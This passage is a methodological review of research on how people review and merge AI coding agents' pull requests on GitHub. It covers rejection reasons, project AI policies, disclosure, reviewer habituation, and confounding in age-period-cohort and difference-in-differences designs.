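Many studies treat a merge as a sign of good work and a rejection as a sign of bad work. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues tested this in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), starting with 11,048 closed agent pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. They removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed, which raised the merge rate from 61% to 63%. They describe the remaining 9,799 as human-reviewed, but many probably had no recorded review, since Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 5,350 pull requests in AIDev's whole curated subset.

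The researchers read 717 of these pull requests, and two people independently coded each one. Of the 353 rejected ones, 126 (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no clear reason for rejection. Agent failures could therefore account for anywhere from 36% to 69% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were failures.

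The reasons for rejection also differed between agents. Projects rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's, but only 24% of Devin's inspected rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying these rates suggests that projects rejected about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's because of a clear failure. If all the unexplained rejections were failures too, the figures would be about 25% and 24%. The samples are too small to show which agent failed more often, but the 17-point gap in rejection rates clearly doesn't measure a difference in quality.

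A merge label doesn't show whether a person helped fix the code. In 56 of the 364 merged pull requests (15.4%), a reviewer either gave feedback that the agent acted on or added their own commits. This was true of 29 of Copilot's 49 and only one of Codex's 167. Peralta and colleagues didn't test the merged code for faults, so their study is better evidence of what rejections mean than of how often projects merge bad work.

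### When project rules change the sample

Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found that projects increasingly write rules about AI contributions, partly to protect maintainers' time and keep contributors accountable. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, identified such policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories they searched, and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as testing or understanding the code, and 48.8% require disclosure.

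These rules are recent. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated policy files in a larger set of repositories, and only eight dated from 2025. Datasets that end in mid-2025, such as AIDev, therefore cover a period when few projects had written rules, and a comparison with 2026 has to account for that difference.

When a project bans agent contributions, its openly marked agent work disappears from the data. Contributors who ignore the ban have a reason to hide the agent's involvement, and their changes are then counted as human. The project also drops out of any comparison within repositories because it has no visible agent pull requests. If projects with bans also have unusually strict review, data from the remaining projects will make oversight look weaker than it is.

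Some projects block users, restrict new contributors or cap the number of pull requests each person can open, which changes who submits. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 projects and found that the merge rate for one-time contributors in 2025 was 18.18% below what its model predicted it would have been without the rise of AI contributions. The method attributes the whole gap to AI, although other things also changed that year. If one-time contributors give up or projects shut them out, review coverage may rise without any reviewer becoming more careful, because newcomers' agent work had received the least outside feedback.

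Disclosure rules change which agent work researchers can see. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 quantum computing projects with eight other scientific Python projects. The eight other projects all ask about AI use in their pull request templates, and contributors disclosed it in a median of 4.56% of pull requests. Only three of the quantum projects ask, and the quantum group's median was 0.43%. The template may not be the cause, since the two groups differ in other ways and disclosure varied more within each group than between them. One person can also largely determine a project's disclosure rate. In one project, a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

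Contributors often don't disclose AI use in work that maintainers object to. Raskin and colleagues examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work. Contributors had disclosed AI use in 14% of them, including 1% where they did so only after a maintainer asked. Some of the other pull requests may not have involved AI, because maintainers sometimes relied on intuition when flagging them.

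Projects also differ on how to disclose agent use. Some require an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, while others forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add by default. A detection rule based on the "Co-authored-by" line would stop detecting agents in a project that banned it, even if they were as active as before.

Rahman and colleagues' survey paper cites research by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich that associates adopting an AI policy with more disclosure and more extensive review. More disclosure alone could make review appear more extensive, though the policy may well have made reviewers more careful. Suppose a project reviews 20% of one set of 50 agent pull requests and 80% of another set of 50. If contributors label only the first set as agent-written before the policy and both sets afterwards, the measured review rate rises from 20% to 50% with no change in reviewing.

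### Remedies and their limits

Comparing agent and human changes within the same repository controls for anything that affects both equally, such as the repository's language, popularity and general standards. It excludes projects with only one kind of change, and doesn't control for differences between the people who work on a project. Comparing changes by the same author in the same project removes many of those differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes one such study, in which projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than the same authors' human ones. But developers still choose which tasks to give the agent, and may keep the hard or important ones for themselves.

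Comparing changes of the same task type, such as bug fixes with bug fixes, reduces that problem. But the categories are broad, and a "fix" can mean correcting a spelling mistake or closing a serious security hole. AIDev's task labels also come from a language model, so some will be wrong. Dividing the data by agent, task and repository soon leaves very few cases. For example, the curated subset has only three performance changes by Claude Code.

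Weighting keeps more of the data. In the example with repositories A and B, 10% of the agents' work is in A and 90% in B. Weighting people's pull requests to the same mix makes their review rate 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%, the same as the agents' rate. Each of the 100 human pull requests in B then counts nine times, so a few unusual ones could change the result considerably. Weighting can't balance anything the records don't contain, such as how well the launcher understood the code.

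Sensitivity bounds show how much missing information could change a result. Suppose 8% of a sample's pull requests have disappeared and people reviewed 60% of the rest. The 8% is about the share of repositories that Russo could no longer reach. The review rate for the full sample must then lie between 55.2%, if nobody reviewed the missing pull requests, and 63.2%, if people reviewed them all.

A similar calculation works for a possible confounder. If its effect on review is the same in both groups, then

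gap explained = difference in how common it is × its effect on the review rate

Suppose the review rate for agents' pull requests is 10 percentage points lower than for people's, and a researcher suspects this is because project owners and members launch more of the agents' pull requests. In Russo's data, the share from owners and members was 16 points higher for agents' pull requests than for people's. To explain the whole gap, pull requests from owners and members would need a review rate 62.5 points lower than those from everyone else, which seems implausible. But about 20% of the agents' pull requests had no identifiable launcher. If owners or members had launched all of those too, a difference of about 27 points would be enough.

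## Separating a reviewer's experience from the passage of time

A fair comparison of agents' and people's changes describes only one period, but much of the worry about oversight concerns change over time. Someone who has approved fifty of an agent's pull requests without trouble may read the next one less carefully. This is habituation if the reviewer's scrutiny falls because of repeated exposure rather than better evidence about the work. Habituation would probably appear in a project's records as rising approval. But approval would also rise if agents wrote better code, if automated reviewers caught faults before a person looked, or if projects changed their rules. All of these may have happened while reviewers were gaining experience.

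### What else changed in 2025 and 2026

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists the date each agent first appears in a selection of 7,156 pull requests from AIDev's curated subset. The table combines those dates with later changes to tools and rules.

| Date | What changed | How it could affect approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2024 | Devin's first pull request in these data | Until late February, the agent average describes Devin alone |
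| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code's first pull request | Little, because it has only 139 in total |
| 1 to 19 May 2025 | First pull requests by Cursor, Codex and Copilot | The average now mixes agents that reviewers treat differently |
| July to September 2025 | Reviews of agents' pull requests by AI products become common | A bot may catch small faults before a person looks |
| 29 September 2025 | Pull requests become part of Claude Code's standard workflow | Reviewers start to see more of a different agent's work |
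| 2026 | Many projects write their first rules on AI contributions | Rules may require approvals or discourage weak submissions |
| 1 September 2026 | GitHub lets administrators count Copilot's approvals | Fewer merges need a person's approval |

Automated review has spread especially fast. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt agents. Adding a review bot can change what people comment on even if they review as carefully as before. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. They found more minor faults but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

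Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's merge rate rose by about 0.77 percentage points a week, from roughly 60% to 80%, while the other agents' rates stayed fairly flat. They could not tell whether Devin had improved or its users had learned to give it clearer tasks. Easier tasks are a less likely explanation, because Devin's work shifted towards new features, which projects merged less often than documentation.

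### Four hundred repeat reviewers

The main study of habituation, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), also uses AIDev's curated subset, which contains 16,895 human reviews by 2,494 people. The study is limited to the 400 people who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, and who together had submitted 11,429 reviews. Fifty-two had submitted 50 or more, but the median reviewer had submitted only 17.

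The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order and split them at the midpoint. Approvals made up 30.1% of the reviews in the earlier halves and 36.8% in the later ones. Averaging over people instead of reviews gave almost the same result, 30.5% and 36.6%. Approval rates rose for 52% of the reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. The average rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶), but it is small compared with the variation between people, whose changes had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

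The researchers also divided the reviews into ten stages, or deciles, from a reviewer's first reviews to the latest.

| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (%) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Requested changes (%) | 11.2 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The 14.5-point rise across the deciles is compatible with the 6.7-point rise between halves. The first five deciles average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, a difference of 7.4 points. The decile figures may also describe fewer people. In the follow-up study of comment wording, Yu and colleagues report nearly identical deciles and say that those deciles come from the 173 reviewers with at least 20 reviews.

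Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of inline comments (comments on particular lines) fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first decile to 0.79 in the last, and the number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. Comments fell most among the people whose approval rates rose most. Yet the median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier halves to 13.5 hours in the later ones.

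Yu and colleagues conclude that this pattern fits habituation under a growing workload better than justified trust alone. They think pull requests waited longer in a queue and then got less attention. They acknowledge that the agents received updates during 2025 and that they had no direct measure of code quality.

### Experience and date rise together

To rule out a general trend over time, the researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each reviewer, predicting approval from the number of the review (first, second and so on) and its date. They had to leave out 52 people who never approved anything and five who always did. Among the other 343, the experience coefficient averaged +0.11 and was positive for 65% of people, while the date coefficient averaged −0.007 and was positive for 46%. The researchers concluded that approval rose because of reviewers' experience rather than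 the passage of time.

The trouble is that one person's experience and the date nearly always rise together. If someone starts on date *s* and submits *v* reviews a month, then by date *t* their latest review is number

*n* = 1 + *v*(*t* − *s*)

Suppose the log-odds of approval (the scale that logistic regression uses) change by *b* with each review and by *c* with each month. The total change per month is then

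*bv* + *c*

If a person reviews at a steady pace, we can estimate only this sum from their record. For someone who submits ten reviews a month and whose log-odds of approval rise by 0.2 a month, the data fit equally well if the whole rise comes from experience (*b* = 0.02, *c* = 0), if it all comes from calendar time (*b* = 0, *c* = 0.2), or if experience raises approval while calendar time lowers it (*b* = 0.05, *c* = −0.3).

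The regression can produce an answer only because real reviewers have busy and quiet spells. With 17 reviews and an approval rate of about 30%, a typical reviewer supplies only about five approvals for estimating two closely related effects. Averaging 343 such estimates reduces the noise but can't remove any bias they share.

Repeated reviews of the same pull request could create such a bias. Suppose a reviewer handles one pull request a week and always comments twice before approving it on the same day. The reviewer's behaviour never changes, but within each day the review number rises while the date stays the same, and the third review is always the approval. A straight-line regression would give coefficients of +0.5 for each review and −1.5 for each week, and a researcher could easily conclude that experience raises approval. The published averages have the same signs. That doesn't prove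 that the published regressions have this bias, but the control can't rule it out.

The size of the two coefficients is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't state how the researchers scaled the variables. If the date is in days, its coefficient of −0.007 is not negligible, since it would lower an approval rate of 30% to about 11% over 180 days. If experience is also unscaled, its coefficient of 0.11 per review would raise a rate of 30% to about 71% over 17 reviews, far more than the study observed. If the researchers instead standardized both variables, experience would account for a rise of roughly 7 percentage points from the first decile to the last, about half of the observed rise.

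### How much a shared trend could explain

Suppose that nobody habituates, but approval of agents' work rises by 2 percentage points a month for everyone because the agents are improving. For a person who reviews steadily for six months, the middle of the first decile falls 0.3 months after the start and the middle of the last at 5.7 months. The expected rise is

(5.7 − 0.3) × 2 = 10.8 points

or about three quarters of the 14.5 points in the study. The assumed trend is close to the observed one, since approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, or about 1.8 points a month. The observed trend could itself include habituation, though, so it doesn't show that the agents improved.

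A trend of this size explains much less for people whose reviews covered a shorter period. The largest rise in the study's breakdown by agent is for Copilot, which arrived last.

| Agent | First pull request in Pinna and colleagues' data | Repeat reviewers | Approval in earlier half | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 19 May 2025 | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 points (5.8 to 12.3) |
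| Devin | 24 December 2024 | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 (−0.8 to 8.3) |
| Codex | 16 May 2025 | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 (−6.4 to 9.6) |
| Cursor | 1 May 2025 | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 (−14.8 to 10.3) |

According to Russo, the curated subset ends on 30 July, so nobody in these data could have reviewed Copilot's work for much more than ten weeks. The middles of the two halves would then be about five weeks apart, and a trend of 2 points a month would produce a rise of 2 or 3 points. Explaining all 9.1 points would take a trend of nearly 8 points a month. That is possible for a new product, but Pinna and colleagues saw no comparable rise in Copilot's merge rate. Something other than a gradual trend probably contributed, perhaps habituation, reviewers learning how to work with Copilot, or a change in how many reviews each pull request needed.

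Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7), which suggests that the cause wasn't an improvement in a single agent. But several agents may have improved at once, and the comparison uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

### What a share of reviews measures

The study's approval rate is the share of reviews that were approvals, not the share of pull requests that a reviewer approved. Most reviews were comments that neither approved nor requested changes, about 61% in the first decile and 52% in the last.

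A rise from 30.1% to 36.8% therefore means reviewers went from one approval per 3.3 reviews to one per 2.7. They may have let more bad changes through, or the agent may have needed fewer corrections before its work was ready. Reviewers may also have started putting all their remarks into one review instead of spreading them over two. How people use the tool matters here, because Copilot's pull requests averaged 4.94 reviews each in Pinna and colleagues' data, while Codex's averaged 1.39. Counting each reviewer's first verdict on each pull request would be a better test.

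The rise in approvals could account for most of the fall in comments, even if reviewers write as much as before whenever they don't approve. Suppose that approvals never include inline comments and that each of the other reviews includes 1.4. As approvals rise from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, the average falls from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. This is an extreme case, because real approvals do sometimes include comments. The changing mix of verdicts would also produce the strong correlation between the two changes (−0.56), which the researchers treat as evidence for habituation.

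Longer waiting times have several possible causes too. The study measures time from the opening of the pull request, so a second or third review has a longer wait than the first even if the reviewer responds immediately to each correction. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, merging also slowed for both agents' and people's changes.

Including only people with at least ten reviews may select those whose experience was improving. Someone who found an agent's work increasingly poor might have stopped after five reviews. The remaining reviewers would then show rising approval partly because the others had left.

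### The comparison with people's pull requests

If reviewers had become more lenient, they should also have approved more of each other's work. To check this, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human pull requests from the same repositories. Approval of these pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, while approval of agents' work rose. By June, the approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' pull requests than for people's.

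The comparison makes a general rise in leniency less likely, but it uses monthly averages and doesn't track individual reviewers. Only 728 of the 1,851 people who reviewed human changes had also reviewed agents' work. When the researchers tried to compare the same people across two calendar periods, only 26 had reviewed enough of the agents' work in both. The mix of agents also changed, from mostly Devin in January to several agents in July.

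The July figure for human changes is especially weak. It comes from 207 reviews, the researchers warn that it is noisy, and it is probably unrepresentative. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) describes a set of 6,618 human pull requests from AIDev that runs from January to June 2025. If this is the same set, as the matching number suggests, every human pull request reviewed in July had been open since June or earlier, and most of the easy pull requests would already have been approved and merged. January has the opposite problem, because all the pull requests under review were new and quick approvals were probably overrepresented. Both problems would make the human approval rate appear to fall. The follow-up study is more cautious and reports no directional change in the human rate.

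Later data suggest that the fall in comments isn't specific to agents' work. In monthly figures from Bodkin and colleagues, comments per thousand lines fell between October 2025 and June 2026 by 36% for changes without detected AI and by 34% for AI changes, partly because changes got larger. The same figures imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell from about 1.33 to 1.10 for changes without detected AI but stayed near 1.1 for AI changes. The October figure for AI changes covers only 616 reviewed pull requests, so a modest fall could have gone unnoticed. Still, if people had been losing interest mainly in agents' work, comments per pull request would more likely have fallen for AI changes and held steady for the others.

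### Habituation, justified trust and workload

Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who had come to trust an agent for good reasons would approve more but keep inspecting just as closely. This is the weakest step in their case for habituation. Someone with good evidence that an agent rarely makes a certain kind of mistake can reasonably spend less time looking for it, as people do with experienced colleagues, so fewer comments are compatible with justified trust. Distinguishing justified trust from habituation requires knowing whether reviewers still catch serious faults, which AIDev doesn't record.

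Experience can also improve the code. Many reviewers launched the agent whose work they review, and with practice they may describe tasks more clearly and choose tasks that suit the agent. Their approval rate would rise with experience, even after a perfect adjustment for the date, because they were reviewing better work. The researchers checked whether pull requests had become smaller and found that the median size was flat. But size doesn't measure how clear the task was or how many faults the code contained.

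A heavy workload could raise approval without habituation. A reviewer with forty pull requests waiting may approve a doubtful one to clear the queue, whether it is their fifth review or their fiftieth. If workload is the cause, approval should rise in busy weeks and fall when the queue shrinks, whereas the effect of habituation should persist. The study found a weak average correlation between waiting time and approval (0.08) that was not statistically significant, but waiting time is a poor measure of workload. A better one is the number of other review requests the reviewer had open at the time, which researchers can reconstruct for the projects that public records cover.

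### A stronger design

A better study would compare people with different amounts of experience who are reviewing the same agent's work in the same month. One suitable model is

log-odds of approval = reviewer effect + agent-month effect + *f*(earlier reviews) + task and workload

The reviewer effect accounts for some people always being more lenient than others. The agent-month effect controls for calendar time by removing anything that changed for everyone reviewing the same agent in the same month, such as an update to Copilot in June. The function *f* describes how approval changes with the number of agent pull requests the reviewer has already reviewed. The outcome should be the reviewer's first verdict on each pull request, so that extra rounds of correction don't count as experience.

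The sample should include reviewers who started at different dates and worked at different rates. If everyone began in May, all of them would be inexperienced in May and experienced in July. If some began in January and others in June, the July data would include both experienced and inexperienced reviewers. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) formalizes a related idea. Comparing groups that started together and have been active equally long can separate a change that affects some groups more than others from a change in the people themselves. For example, an update to Devin should affect Devin's reviewers but not Copilot's.

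Ideally, the agent's version would stay the same throughout the comparison. Public records rarely identify the model, and vendors may release an update to some customers before others, so an agent-month effect controls for the version only approximately. A company that logs the version behind each pull request could make a much cleaner comparison.

The most important addition is a set of changes whose quality is known. With a project's consent, researchers could plant realistic faults in some agent pull requests, stop any faulty change from taking effect, and assign the changes to reviewers at random. If experienced reviewers approved more good changes and caught as many faults, their greater trust would be justified. If they caught fewer faults, and faults had not become rarer, habituation would be a much better explanation. To detect a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of faults caught,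 the study would need about 385 planted faults at each level of experience, and more if each person reviewed several.

### What month effects leave open

Even this model can't estimate a steady effect of experience if experience means months since a person's first review. Experience then always equals the current date minus the start date. The reviewer effect already absorbs the start date, and the month effect absorbs the current date.

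Suppose that Ana starts reviewing agents' work in January and approves 30% of it that month. Ben starts in March and also approves 30% in his first month. Both rates rise by 2 points a month, so from March on, Ana's is 4 points higher than Ben's. Two different explanations would produce these same records. Each month of experience could add 2 points, with nothing else changing. Or experience could have no effect, while agents' work improves enough to add 2 points a month for everyone and Ana has always been 4 points more lenient than Ben.

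Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort problem, because the same identity links a person's age, the current year and the year of birth. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that adding any amount to the slopes for age and cohort, and subtracting the same amount from the slope for period, leaves the fit unchanged. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) proves a similar result for studies in which everyone eventually receives a treatment. A study can detect bends in the path over time but not its overall slope. For example, it could detect a jump in approval in every reviewer's second month, whether that month was February or June. Habituation might look like a slow, steady decline in care, which is the hardest pattern to detect.

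Counting earlier reviews instead of months helps separate experience from time, because people who work at different rates gain different amounts of experience in the same period. If approval rises faster for those who review more, experience is a plausible cause. But this assumes that busy and occasional reviewers would otherwise have followed the same trend. For example, busy reviewers may work on projects where the instructions for agents improve sooner.

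Month effects can also hide habituation. If maintainers across GitHub became less careful at the same time because they saw others approving agents' work quickly, the month effect would absorb the change. An estimate of zero for experience would then mean only that experienced reviewers had not changed more than newer ones. Planted faults are useful here too, because they would show a fall in the share that reviewers catch even if it affected everyone.

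### More approval and more review at the same time

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests without human review had fallen from over half to about 12%, and they describe this trend as the opposite of what the habituation study found. The two results are compatible, because Agarwal and colleagues measured how often somebody reviewed a change, while the habituation study measured the verdicts of people who were already reviewing. The periods also overlap only from May to July 2025, and most of the later improvement in review coverage happened after the habituation data end.

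Suppose projects receive 100 agent pull requests in May and another 100 the following February, and nobody reviews any of them more than once.

| | May | February |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by repeat reviewers | 40, of which they approve 12 (30%) | 40, of which they approve 16 (40%) |
| Reviewed by newcomers | 0 | 48, of which they approve 12 (25%) |
| All reviewed | 40 | 88 |
| Approval rate across all reviews | 30% | 32% |

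Coverage more than doubles even though every repeat reviewer may have become less careful. The overall approval rate barely changes because new reviewers are stricter.

Individual and overall trends can even go in opposite directions. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) found that the average Reddit comment became 20% shorter between 2007 and 2014. Yet the comments of people who joined in 2010 were 11% longer in 2014 than in their first year, and other early groups also wrote longer comments over time. The overall average fell because later users wrote shorter comments and greatly outnumbered the earlier ones.

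A new project rule requiring approval before merging could also produce both trends. Coverage would rise because every merged change would have a review, and approval rates could rise even if reviewers read the code just as carefully as before.

Researchers could test these explanations by analyzing both trends in the same projects and months. They would report the share of agent pull requests that received a human review, then group the reviews by how many agent pull requests each reviewer had seen before. If that share rose mainly because new people started reviewing, while experienced reviewers' approval rates rose relative to those of newcomers in the same projects, the example in the table would be a reasonable description. If both groups' approval rates jumped in the month when a project began to require approvals, the new requirement would be the more likely cause.

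## Comparing the same people before and after they adopt agents

Reviewers gain experience gradually, so its effect is hard to separate from the passage of time. The start of agent use is easier to date, and people start in different months. Researchers can therefore compare how someone's work changed around their start date with how colleagues' work changed over the same months. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

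### Four cells and one assumption

Suppose some of a company's developers start using an agent in June and the others never do. The outcome is the share of each group's pull requests that a person reviews.

| | Before June | After June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who adopted | 80% | 66% | −14 points |
| Developers who did not | 84% | 76% | −8 points |

Coverage fell by 14 points among developers who adopted the agent and by 8 points among those who did not. After June, adopters' coverage was 10 points lower than non-adopters', but it had already been 4 points lower before. Subtracting the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change, −14 − (−8) = −6 points, removes both the shared decline and the earlier gap from the estimate of the agent's effect.

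This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the agent, the adopters' coverage would also have fallen by 8 points, to 72%. The groups can start at different levels, but the assumption fails if, for example, the adopters were also moving to a product with looser rules. Trends can also be parallel in percentage terms but not in counts, as when one group's monthly reviews fall from 40 to 30 and another's from 20 to 15.

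### When people adopt at different times

Researchers call it staggered adoption when people start in different months. Someone who starts in September can serve as a comparison for someone who started in June, but only until September. The usual model is

log(*y*) = person effect + month effect + *β* · adopted + error

*y* is one person's outcome in one month, such as the number of pull requests they opened. As in the model of reviewers' experience, the person effect accounts for lasting differences between people, such as skill or role, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected everyone equally, such as a holiday or a new company rule. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the person uses AI and 0 otherwise. *β* is therefore the average change in *y* with adoption after accounting for the other terms, and the error is the part of *y* that the model doesn't explain.

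The model uses the logarithm of the outcome, so adoption multiplies the outcome itself by e^*β*. A *β* of 0.2 means an increase of about 22%. Zero has no logarithm, so months without any pull requests drop out unless the researcher uses a different model, such as a Poisson regression.

Nobody can observe what adopters would have done without AI, but an event study can make the parallel trends assumption more or less plausible. It replaces *β* with a separate coefficient for each month before and after adoption, usually measured against the last month before adoption. The coefficients for the months before adoption should be close to zero. If they are already falling, something other than adoption was probably affecting the outcome. Even flat coefficients can't rule out a change that begins in the same month as adoption, such as a move to a new team.

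An event study with calendar-month effects also needs people who never adopt agents. Among adopters alone, the effect of months since adoption can't be separated from the effect of calendar time, for the same reason that the effect of a reviewer's months of experience can't be.

### One company's private records

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* applied this design to a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and uses logs of who had used Cursor or Claude Code each month. GitHub's public records contain no such logs, so the study is a useful check on findings based on them. The main estimates cover the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451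 had used at least one of the tools and 113 had used neither.

Pull requests per active developer at the company rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
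| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent approvals from people | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The 48% cited earlier for this company was the peak before the June announcement, and it covers only merged pull requests.

These percentages can make individual reviewers look more careless than they were. If the shares and the growth in volume start from the same period, then for every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end. People commented on about 39 of the first group and 65 of the second. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on roughly the same number as before. The median reviewer kept submitting about three commented reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. But the number of pull requests with no human review rose from 11 in the first group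 to about 99 in the second. This pattern fits a shortage of reviewers' time at least as well as it fits habituation.

Human review declined for other code as well as for AI-written code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were just as likely to receive a human review as the others. The labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merge or closure. The company may have applied the label more often to safer changes, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI authorship.

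### Four estimates of the same effect

The study's main causal estimates concern the number of pull requests that developers opened, not how people reviewed them. They still matter for research on review because they show how much a result can depend on the way a model handles calendar time. The researchers used two versions of the model above, as well as newer estimators by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess and by Callaway and Sant'Anna.

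| Method | *β* | Change in monthly pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: person effects and one shift in June 2025 | +0.354 | +42% |
| Person effects and month effects | +0.201 | +22% |
| Borusyak and colleagues | +0.132 (p < 0.10) | +14% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +0.162 (not significant) | +18% |

The baseline model allows for only one company-wide shift. But output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, when most developers were already using AI, so the model's estimate of adoption's effect includes part of that rise. Adding month effects removes the shared rise and lowers the estimate by about 40%.

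Another weakness of the model with month effects is that it still compares people who adopt later with people who have already adopted. Suppose an agent raises a developer's output from 100 to 110 in the first month and by another 5 each month after that. One developer starts in January and another in April. From March to April, the second developer's output rises by 10, from 100 to 110, while the first developer's rises by 5, from 120 to 125. Using the first developer as the comparison gives an effect of 10 − 5 = 5, half the true first-month effect of 10.

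The newer estimators avoid this by using only people who haven't yet adopted, or never do, as comparisons. Borusyak and colleagues' method estimates the person and month effects from observations without AI, uses them to predict each adopter's output without AI, and subtracts that prediction from the actual output. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method makes a separate comparison for each group of people who started in the same month, then averages the results.

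In the example, the older method's estimate is too low, but at the company the newer methods gave even lower estimates than the older one. This is probably because the comparison group had almost disappeared. After the last model release in the study, the sample contained only 61 developer-months without logged AI use. Output was also rising among the remaining non-users, and the newer methods assume that adopters' output would have risen similarly anyway.

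The researchers argue that this understates an effect that grows with use. But the newer estimators allow for growing effects, so the argument is strongest if AI also raised output in the comparison group. It may well have, because 36 of the 113 supposed never-adopters had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-written. If the comparison group's output rose for another reason, such as pressure to meet the target, the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth.

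The event study supports parallel trends on average. With month effects included, the coefficients before adoption ranged from −0.01 to +0.12, and none was significant. Output then rose in the first month after adoption. But for the heaviest AI users, the coefficients before adoption ranged from −0.7 to +0.6, so their apparent tripling of output is much less reliable. AI use probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

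### Automated review reached everyone at once

This design can't show how automated review affected human review at the company, even though that is the most important question for oversight. Automated review reached all developers around June 2025. After that, 82% of pull requests received an automated review, whether or not the author used AI that month. Month effects remove any change that all developers share, including any effect of the review bots.

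In the four-cell example, the 8-point fall among non-adopters could come from review bots, heavier workloads or a new target. The estimated effect on adopters would be −6 points whichever was the cause. The company's data on comments have the same limitation. In the baseline model, a measure of human comments per pull request rose by 0.037 log points with a developer's own adoption and by 0.340 for everyone after June 2025. Nearly all of the increase was therefore shared, and its cause can't be identified from the dates because the bots, the productivity target and possibly other changes began at about the same time. The researchers sensibly report the company-wide review trends as descriptions, not as effects of AI.

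Adopters and non-adopters often depend on the same reviewers. If adopters open twice as many pull requests, the queue grows for everyone, and non-adopters' work may also receive less review. Subtracting the change among non-adopters would then understate the harm AI caused. Comparing teams or projects with separate reviewers would reduce this problem.

Some changes in public data may also be shared by projects that adopt agents and projects that don't. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests that went unreviewed fell over time, but every project in their sample had agent pull requests, so their data can't show how much review would have changed without agents. In the data from Bodkin and colleagues, comment rates fell both with and without detected AI, so comparing the two groups would miss most of the decline.

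### Cursor adoption in open-source projects

Some of the same researchers had already used staggered difference-in-differences on public projects. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, identified 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these to 1,380 repositories that showed no sign of Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar past activity.

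The number of lines added rose by 29% on average after adoption, but the gain was limited to the first two months. The number of commits did not change significantly on average. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases persisted.

The quality results depend on the estimator. Those figures come from Borusyak and colleagues' method. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave changes of −10% for warnings and −4% for complexity, neither significant. It estimates effects separately for each month's adopters, and many of these groups had fewer than 100 repositories. It also adjusted only for project characteristics before adoption, while the main analysis adjusted for later changes as well, including changes in codebase size, which Cursor could affect.

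The increase in lines added was significant under all three methods the researchers tried. The study therefore gives stronger evidence of more code to check than of worse code. It didn't measure whether people checked the code.

### Dating adoption from a configuration file

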